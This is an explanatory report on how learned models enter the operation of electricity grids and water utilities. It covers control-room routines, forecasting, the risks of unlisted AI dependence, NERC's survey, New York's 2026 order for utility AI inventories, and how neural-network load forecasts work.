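# How machine learning enters the operation of power grids and water utilities

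## How power and water systems are run, and where machine learning can enter

Electric grids and public water systems run continuously because customers use power and water at all hours, without notice. A grid carries power from generators over high-voltage transmission lines to local networks, and from there to homes and businesses. A water utility takes water from rivers, lakes or wells, treats it, and pumps it into storage and out through mains; sewers carry the used water to another plant for cleaning. Computers have helped to run both systems for decades. Machine learning, which came later, is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting it to data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote. A program made this way is called a learned model. Learned models have mostly reached utilities in small steps, as a better forecast, a recommendation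 on an operator's screen or a new feature in software that the utility already owned. The good or harm a model can do depends on the decision it informs, and utilities were making most of these decisions before they had learned models.

### A day in an electricity control room

A system operator is the organisation that balances supply and demand and keeps a transmission grid within its limits. Great Britain has one, the National Energy System Operator (NESO). The United States has more than 60 organisations responsible for balancing, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*. One of them, PJM, serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to its *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026). Supply has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, which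 is 50 cycles a second in Britain and 60 in North America. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, supply drops further, and the whole grid can collapse.

Preparation for each day starts with a forecast of demand. According to NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?*, British forecasters begin weeks ahead and refine the forecast until about 24 hours before the power flows. They use the weather, demand curves from earlier years and estimates of behaviour, such as how many televisions will be on during a football final. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains that they must also estimate wind and solar output on local networks, because staff in the national control room cannot see it.

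The forecast is an input to unit commitment, the decision, usually made a day ahead, about which power plants will be running and available. The decision is made in advance because a large plant may take hours to start and must then run for a minimum time. Mathematically, it is an optimisation problem in which each plant is set to on or off for every hour, so that the total cost is as low as possible while the running plants can meet the forecast demand with some capacity to spare. PJM solves much of it through a day-ahead market, in which generators make offers and PJM issues a schedule from them. According to PJM's public lessons, its engineers then compare the schedule with the expected load and may call up more plants.

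Operating reserve is spare generating capacity that covers forecast errors and failures. In Britain the amount currently equals the largest single source feeding the system. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), from an association of grid engineers, gives much the same rule for American balancing areas. Suppose a system operator forecasts an evening peak of 30,000 megawatts and holds 1,200 megawatts of reserve, enough to replace its largest plant. If demand is 2 per cent above the forecast, meeting it uses 600 megawatts of that reserve. If the largest plant then fails, the remaining reserve covers only half the loss. Control-room staff would normally see the error growing and start more plants, but they can use only plants that start in time.

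On the day itself, dispatch sets the output of each running plant. The calculation runs every five to fifteen minutes to find the cheapest combination that meets the load, according to *Power generation dispatch* from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Between runs, a program called automatic generation control raises and lowers the plants' output to hold the frequency steady. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) report in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a study for the U.S. Department of Energy, that this program often suspends itself when a measurement is missing or bad. Staff then dispatch generation by hand until the fault is fixed.

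Staff must also know what would happen if a piece of equipment failed, and they use the energy management system (EMS) to find out. Its state estimator combines many imperfect measurements into one consistent estimate of the flows and voltages on the grid. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each listed line, transformer or generator in turn, recalculates the flows, and flags any case in which the remaining equipment would exceed its limits. Staff can respond to a flagged case by shifting generation, switching lines or cutting demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces mandatory reliability standards for the bulk grid, requires an assessment of real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes.

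A short circuit leaves no time for any of this, so protection relays respond automatically. They measure current and voltage on a line and trip a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. *Cybersecurity for Distance Relay Protection* (McDermott, Doty and colleagues, 2020) gives typical clearing times for relays that work without a communication link: about 5 cycles of the current (0.08 seconds in North America) for faults in the nearest zone, 25 cycles (0.4 seconds) in the next, and 60 to 90 cycles (1 to 1.5 seconds) in the farthest. If the first breaker fails to open, a backup scheme trips the neighbouring breakers, according to IEEE's *Power System Protection*. Relays are the standard example of a protective function, meaning equipment that acts by itself to prevent damage or injury.

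### A day in a water utility

Water utilities usually have more time, because they can store water. Madison, Wisconsin, uses 26 million gallons a day, and four of its largest reservoirs hold 17.2 million, according to Madison Water Utility's *Imagine a Day Without Water*. When full, those four could meet average demand for about 16 hours. A pump operator refills the reservoirs overnight, when demand is lowest. Around five in the morning, people start to shower and large buildings fill their tanks, so the operator adjusts valves and starts extra pumps to keep the pressure even. The operator has to do all this gradually, because a sudden change in pressure can break a main. The big reservoirs drain through the day, and demand has a second, smaller peak when people come home.

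Water utilities also use forecasts. In *From dusk till dawn*, Clark-James, a technician at Denver Water, explains that a team called load control projects how much water customers will use in the morning, which helps determine how much the treatment plants clean overnight. She spends much of her own shift testing samples by hand and walking the plant, alert to odd sounds and smells. When a tube on a pump burst at four in the morning, she took the pump offline and a colleague started another remotely.

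To be disinfected, water must stay in contact with chlorine for long enough before it leaves the plant. In Oroville, California, the operator calculates the holding time from pH and temperature, according to *How It's Done* (2024), published by the UWUA, an American utility workers' union. The usual method multiplies the chlorine concentration by the contact time and compares the product with a published table. If the table requires 60 milligram-minutes per litre and the water contains 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, the water must be held for 60 minutes.

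Operators can have less time to respond when a wastewater system fails. South Platte Water Renewal Partners' *SPWRP Operators Keep Water Renewal Running* describes an alarm signaling that all the incoming pumps at a treatment plant have failed. Staff then have about four minutes before untreated water backs up and affects other parts of the facility.

### The layers of a control system

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is at the centre of OT in most utilities. It collects field measurements and sends commands to remote equipment. Engineers commonly sort OT into levels with the Purdue Model, a scheme from manufacturing that fits utilities only loosely. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, used it in guidance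 on AI in OT that they wrote with seven partner agencies. Utility equipment falls into the levels roughly as follows, and a learned model could be useful at or above each one.

| Level | What it holds | Utility example | Where a learned model could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensor, valve, circuit breaker | Usually nowhere; the readings become training data for models higher up |
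| 1 | Local controllers | Protection relay, pump-station controller | Inside the controller, as a small pre-trained model that detects abnormal readings |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA screen with tank levels and pump controls | Beside SCADA, looking for early signs of equipment failure and alerting staff |
| 3 | Supervision of a site or region | EMS, archive of past measurements | In maintenance predictions, short-term forecasts and recommendations to operators |
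| 4 and 5 | Planning and office systems | Day-ahead planning, work orders, purchasing | In longer forecasts, data analysis and language-model assistants |

The agencies place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5. The levels have become less separate. NIST, the US standards institute, observed in its 2023 guide to OT security that these systems used to run in isolation on specialised hardware and now increasingly use ordinary computers connected to business networks. A model's level is a poor guide to how much its output affects operations. A demand forecast can come from an office computer or another company and still determine which power plants run the next day.

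### Advice, approval and closed-loop control

An important difference among uses of machine learning is how much a person decides. In advisory use, the model informs a person's decision, as when a planner reads a forecast of tomorrow's peak demand and chooses how much reserve to hold. In approval use, the software proposes a specific action, such as starting a second pump at 3 a.m., and an operator must accept it before anything happens. In closed-loop use, the model acts without confirmation, as when a controller varies a pump's speed all night. Closed-loop control is old in both industries. In power grids, automatic generation control and protection relays have long acted on rules written by people, whereas a learned model gets its rules from data.

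CISA and ASD's ACSC make a similar distinction between passive and active AI. A utility can put a passive system's recommendations through its normal procedure for approving changes, whereas problems with an active system can escalate before operators notice them. Human review offers less protection, though, if the person has only seconds to decide and no other source to check the recommendation against. The agencies also warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

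At any level of automation, a learned model can drift, which means it loses accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data. Municipal Sewer & Water's *Staying at Home Is Changing the Way Madison Uses Water* (2020) reported how the water system was affected when residents stayed at home in the spring of 2020. Its pump operators had usually spent weeknights preparing for the morning rush. A model fitted to earlier mornings would have kept predicting the old rush. The software would have run normally and its output would have looked as orderly as before, so only a comparison with actual use would have exposed the error. A handwritten pumping schedule can also become outdated, but the person who wrote it at least knows what it assumed.

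When a tool gives a bad output or none, or the utility withdraws it, the operator uses a fallback method. NIST recommends designs that can step down from full automation to emergency operation, with people more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds of performance and safety below which a non-AI system takes over. Either arrangement needs people who have practised it. Operators at PJM train for eight weeks a year, partly in simulations, and a second control room works in parallel with the first at all times.

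### The exclusion assumption

Given these difficulties, many people's first instinct is to keep learned models away from anything dangerous. The exclusion assumption is the belief that a safety-critical system will stay safe if its owners keep AI out of it. The narrow form excludes learned models only from protective functions, such as relays and the trips that stop a pump when pressure gets too high. The broad form excludes them from all of operations, including forecasts and advice.

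The case for excluding machine learning begins with rare but very damaging failures. In February 2021 extreme cold took a large amount of generation offline in Texas, and the system operator, ERCOT, had utilities cut off customers in rotation over three days to stop the grid from collapsing. The event gives a sense of the harm a wrong action at a bad moment could do, though it is not evidence about AI. Models also have the least data on events of this kind. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that grid records consist overwhelmingly of normal operation, with a very small share of the large disturbances that matter most, and that the layout of the grid keeps changing. A model can therefore have an excellent average score without having been tested in the conditions that engineers fear.

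This makes learned behaviour hard to verify. An engineer can derive the settings of a conventional distance relay from the electrical properties of the line, then inject known currents and voltages to check that the relay trips when it should. There is no comparable derivation for a neural network with millions of fitted parameters, so testers depend heavily on trials. If a device fails with probability *p* each time it has to act, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a device with *p* = 0.001 would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The trials must also resemble future emergencies, which is difficult to establish given the shortage of records. Tools that explain a model's individual decisions might help, but CISA and ASD's ACSC consider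 it an open question whether they are adequate for OT. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Simple deterministic methods, which give the same output for the same input by steps that anyone can follow, already do many of these jobs. The chlorine calculation needs a table and one division, and setting a reserve equal to the largest source needs no training data. A learned model has to outperform such methods by enough to justify the added complexity, and the agencies tell owners to consider whether an established capability would suffice before turning to AI. Cassiadoro and colleagues add, from control-room experience, that operators switch off tools that raise too many false alarms and that tools they trust can lead them to take costly and unnecessary actions. They concluded in 2021 that AI applications could assist operators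 but could not replace the existing real-time tools.

People act on forecasts and advice, so an error in either can affect the equipment through their decisions. In the earlier example, a 2 per cent forecasting error used up half the reserve even though no model controlled any equipment.

### Unvetted dependence and five questions

Under either form of the assumption, a utility has to know where it uses learned models. Unvetted dependence means relying on a learned model for operating decisions when nobody has listed it, tested it for that use or kept a practised substitute. It can arise without anyone deciding to automate. For example, a planner starts consulting a purchased forecast alongside the in-house method, finds it more accurate and stops maintaining the old method. Some years later, the colleague who understood the old method retires. The model is still only advisory, but the planner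 no longer has anything to check it against.

CISA and ASD’s ACSC recommend precautions against each part of this. Owners should keep an inventory of AI components and of whatever relies on them, test a system away from live operations first, and work out in advance how to bypass or replace it. The guidance is voluntary, so what a utility has actually done is a matter of fact to establish case by case. Five questions help to establish it:

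1. What decision does the model feed? The same forecast error costs little in a monthly summary for managers and a good deal in unit commitment.
2. Who chose the model? The utility may have specified it, or a supplier may have added it to a product already in service.
3. Who tested it, and for this use? Good results on a vendor's past data do not establish good results on another network in a cold snap.
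4. How long is there to catch an error? A day-ahead forecast leaves hours and a dispatch instruction leaves minutes. The fastest relays clear a fault in less than a tenth of a second.
5. What is the fallback, and when did the staff last work with it?

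## What utilities know about the AI they already use

A utility can answer these questions only for the learned models it knows about. Two American bodies have tried to find out what is in use. NERC gathered survey responses and interviews for its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, ordered utilities to list all their uses of AI. NERC's interviews suggest that some of the people who would have to write such a list could not say which of their tools use AI.

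### What NERC's survey measured

NERC received 47 responses and supplemented them with informal interviews. Of the respondents, 38 per cent (about 18) used AI to predict future events, and 30 per cent (about 14) banned public AI tools, such as browser-based chatbots. Respondents also scored a list of uses from 0 to 5, and demand prediction had the highest mean score, 2.83.

These figures are rough. Even if NERC had drawn its 47 respondents at random, the 38 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, a range of 24 to 52 per cent. The respondents also selected themselves. People with an AI project to describe may have been keener to answer, which would make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because NERC enforces the standards that grid operators must meet, and a cautious operator might prefer not to tell its regulator about an experiment.

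The mean score is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much respondents agreed. A mean close to 2.83 could result from nearly everyone answering 3, or from a sharp division in which a little over half answered 5 and the rest answered 0. The ranking is more believable than the score because demand prediction is an easy place to start. System operators have years of records to train a model on, and they find out the next day how wrong the forecast was.

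Other work from the same period is more about what AI could do than what utilities already use. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), co-written by Antoine Marot of the French grid operator RTE, surveyed a larger group of 110 experts. It asked where and how machine learning could advance the tools for operating and planning networks, so its results cannot confirm or correct NERC's 38 per cent. The paper concluded that system operators would have to change how they do research and development if they wanted AI to progress faster while keeping testing and safety standards high.

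CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in network operation in early 2022, and the group finished a seven-chapter brochure by mid-2024. CIGRE said it set up the group because everyone involved needed to understand how mature these techniques were and how far operators had adopted them, which suggests that they did not already understand this.

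Lists that operators publish voluntarily are another kind of evidence. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists applications in the operations and planning of system operators like itself, including software that could give control-room staff information and recommendations in real time. ERCOT chose what to include, and an application's presence on the list does not mean it is in service. The trade publication Utility Dive stated in 2026 that utilities already used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for load and weather forecasts, vegetation management and demand response, but it gave no count.

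### Tools that staff misidentify

Some participants in NERC's interviews did not know that a forecasting tool they used was machine learning, and others thought a tool used AI when it did not. A larger survey would not fix this problem.

Both mistakes are easy to make. A demand forecast reaches the control room as a curve or a column of hourly numbers. It looks the same whether the software fitted a neural network to ten years of demand or found a similar day from last year and adjusted it for temperature. Staff judge the forecast by how close yesterday's was to actual demand, and they seldom need to ask how it was made.

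The opposite mistake, taking conventional software for machine learning, is also understandable, because control rooms have long had software that does difficult things without learning anything. A state estimator uses current measurements and the known equations of the network to calculate voltages where no sensor is working. A unit commitment program compares more combinations of power plants than a person could check, using costs and limits that somebody entered. Product names add to the confusion, since words like "smart" and "predictive" can describe either kind of software.

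Some tools are hard to classify even for someone who knows how they work. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to past demand and temperature and uses it to forecast tomorrow's demand. The line's slope and height come from data, so on a strict reading it is a learned model with two parameters. It can also drift. If thousands of households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, demand on cold days will rise faster than the line predicts. But the engineer can plot the line and see whether the slope is sensible, which nobody can do with a network of a million parameters. Two careful people could therefore give NERC different answers about how to classify this tool.

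Misidentification also changes what the 38 per cent could mean. Let *p* be the true share of respondents who use learned models for prediction, *m* the share of those users who do not realise it, and *f* the share of non-users who wrongly think they do. The share who report using AI is then

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose 40 per cent of respondents who use learned forecasts don't know it, and 5 per cent of non-users wrongly believe they use them. A reported 38 per cent then corresponds to a true share of 60 per cent. If instead 5 per cent of users are unaware and 20 per cent of non-users are mistaken, the true share is 24 per cent. These error rates are invented, because informal interviews can establish that both mistakes happen but not how often. The survey therefore can't show whether most respondents use learned forecasts or only about a quarter do.

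### What happens to a ban

Suppose a control-room manager tells staff to stop using AI. A planner who does not know that the demand forecast comes from a neural network keeps using it. A colleague who wrongly believes that the unit commitment program is AI stops using it and builds schedules by hand, which is slower and more error-prone. The manager reports that the control room has no AI, so nobody watches the forecast for drift or practises working without it. This is unvetted dependence, and the ban has made it harder to discover. Staff may even avoid asking a supplier how a product works, since the answer could force them to give up a tool they like.

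A ban on public AI tools, which 30 per cent of respondents reported, is easier to enforce because an IT department can block websites and people generally know when they are typing to a chatbot. It can stop an employee from pasting confidential grid data into another company's service, but it does not affect a learned model inside purchased forecasting software. An organisation could therefore truthfully tell NERC both that it banned public AI and that it used AI to predict demand.

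A ban on all AI in operations would need much more groundwork, because the utility would have to compile an inventory of the AI it already uses. Many people hope a ban would spare them that work. For each product, the utility would have to ask the supplier whether any part of it was fitted to past data, when the supplier last refitted it, and whether an update could add a learned component later. Watching the software run is a poor substitute for asking, because a neural network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input, just as a written formula does.

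This problem affects the narrow form of the exclusion assumption less. Relays and safety trips are identifiable equipment, and engineers already calculate their settings and test them one by one, so a learned model would have to pass those checks. The broad form depends on recognising every forecast, spreadsheet and planning tool that informs control-room decisions, and no comparable check covers all of them.

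NERC's position was that arguing over whether to use AI is unhelpful because its use has already begun. That is a fair response to people who think operations are still free of AI and can simply be kept that way, but a weaker one to someone who wants a particular model removed. A utility's reliance on a tool doesn't show that anyone tested it, and the utility can still return to an older method if someone has kept that method working.

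NERC's paper also excludes vendors' use of AI. Given what the interviews found, this is a serious gap, because operators are especially likely to misjudge software that another company built and can change.

### New York's order

Unlike NERC in its survey, the Public Service Commission can require utilities to answer. On 17 September 2026, it opened an inquiry into AI at the state's electric, gas and water utilities. Regulators were concerned that utilities increasingly rely on these systems for day-to-day work, Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. According to Utility Dive, the commission acknowledged that it did not have a clear picture of how widely the utilities were using AI.

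The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition is based on what the system produces and does not mention neural networks or training data.

The commission named seven risks:

- hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact
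- algorithmic bias
- lack of transparency
- data privacy
- misconfiguration
- cyberattack
- "functional brittleness", which usually means that a system works in familiar conditions and fails outside them

Hallucination is mainly a problem in software that generates text, such as a customer-service chatbot. Brittleness is more of a concern in forecasting, because the days when a forecast matters most are often unlike the days in its training data.

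Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its AI policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will then judge whether those are adequate against commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must explain how they use each system and what kind of model it is, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. Utilities must report twice a year, and the first filings were due by 16 November 2026, 60 days after the order. Press coverage of the order is from September, before that deadline, so it describes the filing requirement but not the contents of the filings.

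The order does cite some uses that regulators already knew about. New York utilities use AI to model outages and electricity use. National Grid, a large electricity and gas company, uses a system called GridCARE to help free up capacity to connect large customers. The New York Power Authority, a state-owned producer, has used AI to analyse drone data for vegetation management. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026), published on the day of the vote, lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as areas of growing use.

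Most of these uses are advisory, and errors in them would take very different lengths of time to surface. If an outage model underestimates storm damage, the utility may have too few repair crews ready, and it will know within hours. An image model that overlooks a branch growing towards a line may cause no trouble for months. If software overestimates the spare capacity on part of a network, a utility could promise a connection that it cannot safely supply at peak demand, although engineers would normally have time to check the calculation before the customer started using power. An inventory that recorded only "outage prediction", "drone images" and "connection capacity" would not show what an error could cause or how soon it would surface.

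The companies' first responses were general. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it used AI to improve customer service, find possible equipment problems early and strengthen inspection and mapping. The company did not name the equipment or explain what happens when the model finds nothing wrong. The News International reported that National Grid promised to provide its inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance.

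### Whether a broad definition gives a useful list

New York's commission defines AI by its output, so staff can list a tool without first working out how it was built. Given NERC's interviews, this is a clear advantage, because a planner may not know whether a forecasting tool contains machine learning but does know that it makes predictions. However, conventional software also predicts, recommends and decides. The table applies the definition's wording literally to some familiar tools.

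| Tool | Where its behaviour comes from | Learned model? | Within New York's wording, read literally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network demand forecast | Past demand and weather | Yes | Yes, it makes predictions |
| Model that finds trees near power lines in drone images | Example images | Yes | Yes, its findings guide tree-cutting |
| Customer-service chatbot | Large amounts of text | Yes | Yes, if its answers include recommendations |
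| Unit commitment program | Costs and limits that people entered | No | Yes, it recommends a schedule |
| Contingency analysis | Equations for the flow of power | No | Yes, it predicts the effects of a failure |
| Automatic generation control | Control rules that people wrote | No | Yes, it decides how to adjust output |
| Spreadsheet for chlorine contact time | A published table and a division | No | Arguably, it recommends a holding time |

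The commission probably does not want utilities to list every spreadsheet. Its question about the kind of model suggests that it intends something narrower, because a unit commitment program is neither classical machine learning nor generative AI. But if utilities use that question to decide what to leave out, they must again judge how each tool works, which is where NERC's interviewees went wrong. A safer procedure would be to list everything that meets the broad definition, ask suppliers about the doubtful cases, and then mark which entries are learned models. The first list would be long and somewhat tedious, but omitting a tool does more harm than including an unnecessary one, because a reviewer can remove a spreadsheet from the list but cannot examine a forecast that nobody listed.

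New York's first inventory of AI in state agencies, which covered 2025, used a similar definition. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reported that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies disclosed any AI. They listed 19 programs, ranging from Google Translate to companion robots for older people. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but left out the facial recognition it had used against fraud since 2010. The state's homeland security department disclosed its use of Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but the State Police, which also used it, did not appear in the inventory.

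These omissions may have causes other than the broad definition. The state's policy covered only systems that directly affect the public, and a note with the inventory excluded "back-office or purely internal AI tools". Agencies could also ask to withhold entries for privacy or safety reasons, and the state did not publish how many had done so. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether an internal tool, such as one that ranks permit applications, affects the public. In an April 2025 audit, the State Comptroller had already criticised inadequate guidance and "non-existent training", and predicted that the inventory would miss some uses.

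The utility commission has avoided the largest of these loopholes by asking for all AI uses in a utility's operations. This matters a great deal for grids and water systems, where even a highly internal tool such as a demand forecast helps decide which power plants run. Training remains a problem, though, because a stricter order alone will not help utility employees who have never learned what to look for do better than state officials.

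An inventory of AI also has to define what counts as one use. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina and so outside New York's order, was deploying several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise, along with AI tools for forecasting. An inventory could record the licences as a single product. But one employee might use the product to draft letters and another to summarise equipment faults before a maintenance meeting, and only the second use concerns operations. The utility also planned to use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, but it declined to say which processes they would automate. Organising the inventory by decision rather than by product would fill that gap, because each entry would have to name the work that the software informs or performs.

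Langevin told Zou that the federal government's inventory is more robust than New York's because agencies must determine whether a use could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety, and higher-impact uses go through a multistage review. A utility regulator could instead sort uses by how much they affect operations, asking for a brief entry on a tool that drafts customer letters and a full one on a tool that feeds unit commitment. The full entry would include the test results, the time available to catch an error and the date when staff last worked without the tool. The September reports on New York's order mention the kind of model and the company's general policies, but no requirement to give these details for each use.

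The commission would also need a way to find omissions, since a utility cannot report a model it does not know it has. Zou found the State Police's use of Dataminr in state contract records, and the same method could work for utilities. Regulators could compare each utility's inventory with its software purchases and with the inventories of other utilities that bought the same product. If two utilities use the same forecasting package and only one lists it as machine learning, either one of them has misunderstood what it bought or they are running different versions.

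## Electricity demand forecasting

Demand prediction had the highest score in NERC's survey, and it is probably the oldest use of machine learning in grid operations. Utilities were using neural networks to forecast demand by the mid-1990s. Engineers call demand "load", so they usually call the task load forecasting.

### Neural networks since the 1990s

A neural network is a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the formula closely matches past data. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American utilities, commissioned Southern Methodist University to build one to forecast demand. The university's program, ANNSTLF (Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster), ran on a PC under MS-DOS and forecast hourly demand up to seven days ahead. EPRI's final report on the project, *Hourly load forecasting using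 artificial neural networks* (1995), gave errors of 2 to 4 per cent, depending on the utility.

By then 20 utilities had installed the program and several were using it in live operation. Its developers later reported in *ANNSTLF* (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, 1998) that 35 utilities across the United States and Canada were using it. Both counts come from people who built or sponsored the program, and the utilities counted as using it could have relied on it for their main forecast or only to check another one. Even so, some utilities were planning with neural networks about three decades before New York's commission asked for an inventory of AI.

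The adoption of neural networks may have attracted little notice because they looked like ordinary statistics. McMenamin and Monforte (1998), in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, explained them in economists' terms, as flexible nonlinear equations that a forecaster can estimate by least squares, a standard way of fitting an equation to data. Forecasters who already fitted equations to past demand could see a neural network as a better equation and use it without anyone deciding to automate anything.

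Current systems follow the same outline but use more models. Short-term forecasting was among the first areas where PJM applied machine learning, and PJM (2023) listed 15 models in its forecast. In August 2025 ERCOT described a tool that forecasts two newer quantities, the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible loads such as cryptocurrency mines and some data centres. It averages the forecasts of seven machine-learning models, most of them built from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a neural network designed for sequences. The tool covers only part of Texan demand, and ERCOT may forecast the rest differently.

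### How a forecaster works

Short-term forecasts need only a few kinds of input. Temperature affects heating and air conditioning use. The hour matters because people cook and switch on lights at similar times, and the type of day matters because offices and schools close at weekends and on holidays. Recent demand reflects changes not entered separately, such as a new factory. ANNSTLF used the previous day's demand and weather with an hourly weather forecast. PJM uses past demand and weather, the day of the week, a holiday marker, and weather forecasts that it buys from three vendors.

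The network turns these inputs into a forecast in two stages. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the inputs, written as numbers, with a holiday as 1 and an ordinary day as 0. A small network with *m* intermediate values, called hidden units, calculates the forecast *F* as

*F* = *b* + *v*₁*g*(*z*₁) + *v*₂*g*(*z*₂) + … + *v*ₘ*g*(*z*ₘ)

Each *z*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ⱼₙ*x*ₙ is a weighted sum of the inputs, and *g*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Without *g* the formula would be linear in the inputs. The nonlinearity of *g* lets the network fit demand that rises in both hot and cold weather, or that responds more to a cold morning on a weekday than on a Sunday.

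A network with one hidden unit and one input shows both the method and a weakness. Let *T* be the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and suppose training has produced

*F* = 60,000 + 40,000 × *g*((30 − *T*)/10)

The forecast is 80,000 MW at 30 degrees, about 95,230 MW at 10 degrees and about 99,280 MW at minus 10. The first 20-degree drop adds 15,230 MW and the second adds only 4,050 MW, because *g* is approaching its maximum of 1. If the coldest day in the training data was 10 degrees, the flattening below that temperature comes from the formula, and the data contain no evidence for it.

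Training sets the weights. The computer starts with random weights, forecasts demand for thousands of past hours, and adds up the squared differences between forecast and actual demand. It uses backpropagation to calculate how changing each weight would change this total, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The computer repeats the process many times. Forecasters keep some past data out of training to test the network, since one with enough weights can match its training data almost perfectly and still forecast new days badly.

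The weights become outdated as customers change their equipment. PJM trains its models on three years of data, watches for changes in how demand responds to temperature, and retrains the models as needed, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). ANNSTLF also adjusted its weights during use based on its latest errors.

Finally, forecasters blend the models. PJM takes a weighted average and updates it every hour as new demand and weather data arrive. One simple scheme weights each model in inverse proportion to its recent error. Three models with recent errors of 2, 3 and 6 per cent would get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If they forecast 98,000, 101,000 and 104,000 MW, the blend is 100,000 MW. Averaging helps when some models are too high while others are too low, but it can't remove an error they all share. Fifteen models trained on the same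 three mild winters may all be wrong about a severe one.

### What a percentage error means in megawatts

The usual score is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For *n* forecasts, with *A*ₜ the actual demand and *F*ₜ the forecast at time *t*,

MAPE = (100/*n*) × Σ |*A*ₜ − *F*ₜ| / *A*ₜ

Taking the absolute value removes the error's sign, so a forecast that is 3 per cent too high counts almost the same as one 3 per cent too low. The two errors affect reliability very differently, because a low forecast can leave the grid short of power, while a high one wastes money on unneeded plants.

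Averaging also hides rare large errors. A forecaster who is off by 2 per cent on 29 days and by 12 per cent on the thirtieth has a MAPE of 2.3 per cent. That is better than the score of a colleague who is off by 2.5 per cent every day, although most system operators would much prefer the colleague. The energy consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that the measure was "wholly inappropriate" for this reason.

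In a hypothetical power system, actual demand peaks at 100,000 MW. The operator has committed enough plants to meet the forecast plus 4,000 MW of operating reserve, and the largest plant produces 1,500 MW.

| | Forecast 2 per cent too low | Forecast 8 per cent too low |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 98,000 MW | 92,000 MW |
| Demand above forecast | 2,000 MW | 8,000 MW |
| After using the reserve | 2,000 MW of reserve left | 4,000 MW short |
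| If the largest plant then fails | 500 MW of reserve left | 5,500 MW short |

With the 2 per cent error, the operator can still lose its largest plant without cutting anyone off, but with the 8 per cent error it needs another 4,000 MW even if no equipment fails. Before cutting off customers, which is the last resort, it might start fast gas turbines, buy power from neighbours or pay large customers to use less. Each of these takes time, and the neighbours may be short of power too.

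### How the forecast reaches the power plants

PJM makes separate forecasts for different decisions. *Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020) lists monthly peaks for the next 15 years, hourly averages for the next seven days, and five-minute averages for the next six hours. The seven-day forecast is the one that matters for unit commitment.

In PJM's day-ahead market, demand is set by bids from the companies that supply customers, who bid for the power they expect to need, and not by PJM's own forecast. PJM uses its forecast from about 4:15 p.m., after that market has cleared, to check whether it needs to commit more plants. Staff also use the forecast when deciding whether a plant or a transmission line may go out of service for maintenance. At the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, the 10-day forecast influences day-ahead power purchases and plant dispatch,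 according to TVA's *Winter storm* (2023).

Neither the commitment program nor the approval of an outage is AI in any ordinary sense. Both take a demand figure that may come from a learned model, and an engineer who audited only the commitment program would find it working correctly on a wrong number. (Whether security rules cover the forecasting software is a separate matter.)

A low forecast can also leave the operator without plants it needs later. A plant that takes two days to start will be available only if the forecast made two days ahead is high enough for the operator to start it. A gas plant may also lack fuel, because its owner may not buy gas until the operator commits the plant to run.

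### The 2020 lockdowns

A model can fail even when its inputs look normal. After governments closed schools, shops and offices in the spring of 2020, a 55-degree Tuesday in April had the same temperature, hour and day type as hundreds of earlier days, but the relation between those inputs and demand had changed, much as it did for the water system in Madison. PJM's *Load forecasting supports reliability and efficiency* cites the drop in demand during the pandemic as a change that forced forecasters to adjust their modelling, but it does not show how large the errors were.

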